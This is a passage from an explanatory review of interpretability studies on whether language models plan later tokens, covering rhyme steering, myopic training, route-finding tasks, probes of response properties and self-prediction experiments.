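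1. The next token changes.
2. At least one token between the next one and the later word changes.
3. The later word disappears from the output.

The researchers classify a case as improvisation if a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the later word. If suppressing the feature makes the output nonsense, they label the case "can't say".

In the carrot couplet, which Gemma 2 2B ended on "habit", no set of features met both criteria at any point in the line. A model of this size can meet them, however. Of 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that came several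 tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never sorted by the second element.

The couplet result covers only one prompt, and the first criterion can't detect a plan for a sound. Gemma's features for speech sounds promote fragments of words, so they would fail the criterion even if they influenced the whole line. Nainani and colleagues' conclusion is therefore compatible with the steering results, because a model could carry the required sound over from the first line and choose "habit" only at the end.

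### Which differences explain the conflict

The studies disagree about Qwen3 mostly because they define planning differently. Qwen3 14B can meet Maar and colleagues' standard and fail those of Hanna and Ameisen and of Ma and Rui without any contradiction in the measurements. Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards depends on accepting that a plan can be located at the last word. If the model's state there represents only the request, their remaining evidence for planning is how well the lead-ins fit, which is better than chance in every model but has other possible explanations.

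The last word controls the rhyme more strongly in larger models. In Ma and Rui's experiments on Qwen3, patching the last word redirected 1 percent of samples in the smallest model and 76 percent in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen's steering also worked better in larger models. But size doesn't explain the newline results. Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model in any of the five studies, and patching its newline redirected only 2 percent of samples. Gemma 3 12B showed no effect, while Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller and older Gemma 2 9B from the newline.

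Model family is a better guide, since the only open models with a clear newline effect are Gemma models. But it isn't sufficient either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models don't show the effect. Gemma's tokeniser keeps a comma and the line break after it separate, while the Qwen3 and Llama tokenisers join them into one token. This difference can't be the whole cause, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way as Gemma 3 27B. Nobody has yet identified what distinguishes Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B from the rest.

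The choice of tool seems to explain little of the disagreement. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment on the largest model in each family, using steering instead of patching, and again found an effect at the newline only in Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the newline in that model produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95 percent of samples across layers 30 to 40. Maar and colleagues also found a newline effect in that model with their own prompts.

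Tools do affect how large an effect looks. Jacopin criticises Maar and colleagues for multiplying every steering direction by 1.5, because the directions differ in length, from 4 in one small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison would be fair if Gemma's internal states were longer by a similar factor. When Jacopin tried the method at a fixed depth, the rhyme rate fell from 60 to 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, whereas Maar and colleagues had picked the most effective layer for each model. The criticism is a good reason not to rank models by how well steering works on them, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the last word controls the rhyme, which Ma and Rui confirmed without a multiplier.

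The studies still disagree about the facts of how far the lead-in adapts to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues measured this in Qwen3, as did Hanna and Ameisen, and the two groups reported different results.

### Why planning might appear with scale

Across their tasks, Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improved with model size before backward planning did. They suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model has to represent a later word and also work out what should come before it. The second step uses different mechanisms in different tasks, such as choosing "an" before "accountant" and preparing a line of verse for its rhyme. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways of improving its predictions, and it would learn piecemeal, starting with common cases such as articles. Couplets are rare in ordinary text, so a small model gains little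 from learning to prepare for them.

Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. The model predicts each token of an existing text and always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalised for that one token, but the text then supplies "an" and the model can still predict "accountant", so it never has to finish a sentence that it has started badly. Hanna and Ameisen take this point from a 2024 paper by Bachmann and Nagarajan, and suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model for text it has written itself, could encourage more planning.

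Some evidence from Nainani and colleagues fits this. They compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with its base version on the programming tasks they could classify. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. In one failure, the base model was preparing for two continuations of a formula, one of them wrong. When the researchers suppressed the wrong one, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because instruction tuning is not the same as reinforcement learning, and the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

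The newline results are hard to explain by size alone, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model should then have shown the effect before Gemma 2 9B did. They fit better with the idea that training also matters, but none of the five studies varied the training method while keeping the model the same. Jacopin's experiments can't settle the question either, since they stop at 2.6 billion parameters. He suggests using activation patching to find the smallest model in which the newline controls the rhyme, since the method needs no transcoder and researchers can apply it to any model their hardware can run.

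## How many words ahead the evidence reaches

In a test with articles, required endings or rhymes, the researcher knows which later word to look for. But when a model writes ordinary text, such as an answer to a question or the continuation of a news story, many different words could come ten tokens later, and usually none of them is required. Researchers therefore ask how much they can predict about any later part of the text from the model's current state. Their estimates of how far ahead they can predict range from a couple of tokens to several hundred, largely because they tried to predict different things.

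### Reading the next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model should write "New" and then "York", and the researchers tested whether the state at "in" already contained "York". One method used a linear map to predict the later token from that state alone. Another copied the state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let the model continue. This second method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out what the state contained about later tokens.

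With the trained vectors, the model reproduced the token after the next one in more than 48 percent of 1,000 test cases. A baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs was right in 20.1 percent. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, it was 44, 42 and 37 percent for the three tokens after the next one.

These figures overstate how much a single state contains. At each step, Pal and colleagues gave the second run the tokens that the original run had already produced. The second run therefore had to produce "York" after "New", which is much easier than producing "York" from the state at "in" alone. The linear map did not receive those tokens, and at the layer where the trained vectors worked best, it was right only about a quarter of the time, not far above the baseline. The researchers also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token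 correctly, which favours predictable passages. Where the model was least confident about its next token, the trained vectors recovered the following one 26 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent where it was most confident.

When Ma and Rui used probes to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than predictions from word frequencies. So in text without a set target, researchers can read particular words from the model's state at most a few tokens ahead, and mainly where the text is easy to predict anyway.

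### Why later tokens are readable at all

Later tokens may be readable because of pre-caching, which is computation done to help predict them, or because of breadcrumbs, which are by-products of predicting the next token. An example of a breadcrumb would be GPT-J computing at "in" that the arena is in New York City, which helps it predict "New" and also provides enough information to predict "York".

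To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how a model learns. Training follows a gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its errors. Let ℓ_*j* be the error in the prediction made at position *j*, and let θ_*i* be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. The full gradient is then

Σ_*i* Σ_*j*≥*i* ∂ℓ_*j* / ∂θ_*i*.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction. Those with *j* > *i* adjust the calculation at position *i* to reduce errors at later positions, and only these terms train a model to pre-cache. "Myopic" training leaves them out. A myopic model can still attend to its earlier states, but it wasn't trained to make those states useful later. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to reach that accuracy without pre-caching.

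Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model had an error of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. A third model, which could not use earlier positions, had an error of 5.33. Using the earlier text therefore reduced the ordinary model's error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94 percent of that reduction. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but soon did worse.

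*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* found a larger gap in tiny models trained to write children's stories, which reached an error of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for a less local property, how far into the story a passage came. So breadcrumbs may explain most of what GPT-2 does with web text without explaining every model or every kind of text.

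The same researchers also tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Retraining it would have cost too much, so they switched off one feature at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed. If *d*_*j* is the change in the prediction of token *j* after an intervention at position *i*, their measure is

*Q* = (Σ_*j*>*i*+1 *d*_*j*) / *d*_*i*+1.

A feature with a high *Q* matters more for later tokens than for the next one, which suggests pre-caching. The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with a high *Q* than on others, whereas they should have relied on them most if pre-caching made later tokens readable. Many of the features with extreme values of *Q* responded to computer code or other formal text, so Gemma may well pre-cache some information,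 but not mainly the kind that reveals the next few words.

This is good evidence for breadcrumbs, but it is not evidence against planning. When Qwen3 represents "accountant" before writing "an", the representation helps predict both the next token and the one after it. Myopic training would encourage this representation even if it only helped predict "an", so it would count as a breadcrumb, although Hanna and Ameisen count it as planning. But a representation of "rabbit" at a line break has little bearing on the first word of the next line, so the model would probably have to learn it through pre-caching.

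Some pre-caching does not involve a later word. In one artificial task, the model had to find which token most often followed "A". To do this, it had to record at each position whether the previous token was "A". This record described only the earlier text, and it did not help predict the next token at that position. Myopic models could not learn the task.

### A short route can need more planning than a long line

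Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that make different demands. They trained small models, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, either to continue sentences from an invented grammar or to find routes through a network of numbered points. They then measured how much the model's processing of the prompt had in common with its state just before each later token. Their measure was mutual information,

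I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))],

which is zero when *A* and *B* are unrelated. Internal states are too detailed to count directly, so the researchers trained a separate network to assign each one a code from a limited list, and counted how often the codes occurred together.

On the grammar task, the mutual information between the processing of the prompt and the model's later states was highest for the state before the first new token. Ten tokens later, it had dropped to about a fifth of that value. On the route task, it did not decline steadily.

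For example, suppose the prompt lists the connections 1–4, 7–5, 9–2, 1–7, 4–9 and 5–8, and asks for a route from 1 to 2. The answer is "1 4 9 2". After writing "1", the model has to choose between 4 and 7, and the numbers themselves give no reason to prefer either. It has to find that 2 connects to 9, 9 to 4, and 4 to 1. Xu and colleagues would count this as a depth of three, although the token that depends on it comes next. Once the model has written "4", the only way forward is 9, so almost all the difficulty is in choosing between 4 and 7. If it writes "7", it reaches a dead end, and it can't recover by adding a few words as it could in a poem.

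In the couplet "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that dawn would end the night", "night" is the eighth token of the second line. If the model picks it at the line break, it has to store only that one item, however long the line is, whereas each extra stop on the route adds another step.

The model seems to find the later stop first. On routes with two intermediate stops, its processing of the prompt resembled the state for the second stop more than the state for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might, which in this example would mean finding 9 before 4. With ordinary training, the models solved 92 percent of the puzzles with two intermediate stops but only 60 percent of those with four. The longer routes added only two tokens of distance, so the extra depth is the likelier cause of the drop. Training the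 models to predict several tokens at once raised their success rate on the four-stop puzzles to 85 percent.

Each puzzle had two correct routes and an incorrect decoy, with no stops in common. In solved puzzles, the models' processing of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the unwritten correct route as with the decoy. The ratio was only 1.45 on the longer routes. The models had apparently worked out something about both solutions before writing either, much as Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

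The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The prompt determines which routes are correct, so a state that only encodes the prompt well could share information with those routes, although the comparison with the decoy makes this explanation less likely. The researchers also didn't change the states to see whether the routes changed. The experiment is better evidence that lookahead depends on the task than of how the model looks ahead.

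### Predicting properties of a whole answer

The longest distances come from probes that predict a general property of the answer instead of a particular word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded the state from which a model produces the first token of its answer. They trained small neural networks to predict six things from it:

- the length of the answer
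- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining itself
- whether that kind of answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the correlation between the probe's ranking of answers by length and the actual ranking was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.64 on prompts from a different collection. The corresponding correlations for the number of reasoning steps were 0.82 and 0.66. Some of these answers ran to hundreds of tokens, and Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the whole response in advance.

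The prompt alone could explain much of this. Anyone who reads "Write an essay on the French Revolution" can predict a longer answer than for "What is the capital of France?", and a harder maths problem usually takes more steps. A probe can learn these patterns from a state that only describes the question. The scores for the four multiple-choice-style properties beat random guessing, but that is weak evidence of planning when the question itself contains clues. A more informative test would train the same probe on the states of a different model that has only read the prompt. If that probe predicted the answer's length equally well, the question would be enough to explain the result without assuming a plan.

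The length probe worked less well on the version of Qwen2-7B without instruction training, where the correlation was 0.57. Instruction training may strengthen planning, as the researchers suggest, but it also makes answer lengths more regular and so easier to guess.

For one of the six properties, the animal in a story, Hanna and Ameisen directly tested whether the model uses the information. Their task was nearly the same as Dong and colleagues'. A probe could again predict the animal, but replacing the state it read from seldom changed the animal the model wrote, so the probe's success is poor evidence of a plan. From all their experiments, Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

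### Asking a model for its own later words

A tester without access to a model's internal state can ask the model which word it will write. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 open-ended writing prompts. Models had to name the first, second or third word of the answer they would normally write, immediately and without written reasoning. The researchers then had each model answer the prompt and checked whether the word matched. Success rates ranged from 38.2 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 55.8 percent.

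These rates combine all three positions, which makes them hard to interpret. Naming the first word requires no lookahead, since the model can start its answer as usual and stop. A model that was right 90 percent of the time on the first word and 40 percent on each of the other two would score 57 percent overall, so the tester would need a separate score for each position. Many answers also open with the same few words, such as "Once upon a", so the tester would need to compare each score with the result of always guessing the most common word in that position.

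Even a high score on the third word would show only that the model can work it out when asked. It might not do so during ordinary writing. Working it out may also take some depth, because the third word depends on the first two, which the model has to choose without writing them.

Across all tasks, Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). They see this as a sign that models have privileged access to what they will do. A simpler explanation would also fit the word task, because a model that favours certain openings will favour them both when guessing and when writing.

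A training experiment by the same group shows how a model could give the right answer without forecasting. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use an arbitrary word from a list of 50 as the first or second word of its answer. When they then asked the model what its first or second word would be, it named the trained word more accurately than before, although its training had not included that question. The model had linked each question to a word, and it could use that link both to answer the question and to describe its answer.

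### When an answer stops changing

Some researchers ask how long before the answer appears the model's preference becomes stable. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* examines this in Qwen3-4B with simple sums. In the main task, the model had to say whether *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* is even, using a fixed template of five lines. It wrote the two partial sums, the total and "even" or "odd", and only then its verdict. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

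δ = log P("yes") − log P("no"),

using the probabilities that the model would assign to a final line with each answer if that line came next. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 percent of the probability the two share, and a δ of −2 means the same for "no". They counted the answer as settled from the first point where δ was at least 2 in the direction of the eventual answer, provided that the model's favourite never changed after that.

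The table gives the averages, in tokens. The last column comes from a second experiment with stricter templates.

| Task | Position of the answer | Settled this long before it | Same, with stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is *a* + *b* greater than *c* + *d*? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

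The even-or-odd results are weak evidence of looking ahead. The model writes "even" or "odd" on the line above its verdict, only a few tokens before "yes" or "no". We would expect a lead of about four tokens from a model that reads the answer from text it has already written. The test also lets the model write out its working, so it can't show what the model does in a single pass.

In the first experiment's comparison task, the model had to say which of two sums was larger, which is often possible without calculating either. Its answer settled about five tokens into the response, before it had written much of its working. The model was right only 84 percent of the time, and eight of its ten wrong answers had also settled early, by 19 tokens on average. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will write, whether or not that answer is correct.

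It also depends on hindsight. In the first even-or-odd task, the model's preferred answer changed about four times per response. A rule that stopped at the first strong preference to hold for three tokens picked the eventual answer 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Steering the internal state moved δ by at most 0.12 on average, compared with a typical distance from zero of about 2.6, and never changed a written answer. A stable preference is therefore not yet a commitment, meaning a state that causes the later word. The preference also couldn't have shaped much of the lead-in, because the template had fixed most of that text.

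### First steps that don't fit what follows

If a model planned a whole sequence before starting, its first item should fit the rest. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that the first item sometimes doesn't fit. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and asked for 64 more. The models' later numbers mostly centred on the curve's average, but the first was often too low. When the curve's average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 over 100 runs, and Qwen's averaged 8.5.

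The researchers then gave each model its own 64 numbers as the examples and asked it to continue. Llama's first number now averaged 9.4 and Qwen's 10.2. Across both models and seven averages, the first number was significantly off in 10 of 14 cases with the random examples and in 6 of 14 with the model's own.

Yan and colleagues explain this by saying that the model starts with a biased plan, because the prompt doesn't resemble its own writing, and that the plan improves as the model adds its own text. The results would look much the same if the model had no plan for the sequence and only revised its estimate of the average after each number. Under either explanation, the model had not correctly planned the whole sequence before it began.

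Their other experiment looked for signs of planning inside the models. They asked each model for 60 random guesses of the heights of British adults and tried to predict each guess from the model's state eight tokens, or three guesses, earlier. Late in the sequence, the state accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's, far more than at the start. The researchers interpret this as the model following its plan more closely. But they always took the most likely token, which tends to make models repeat themselves. Once a list starts to cycle through the same heights, the current guess is enough to predict the one three ahead, whether or not the model represents it in advance.

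To rule this out, Yan and colleagues could replace the state eight tokens before a guess with one from another sequence and see whether that guess changes while the guesses in between stay the same. They also leave open whether free text shows the same pattern. There, a false first step might be an opening that suits a different ending from the one the model writes.
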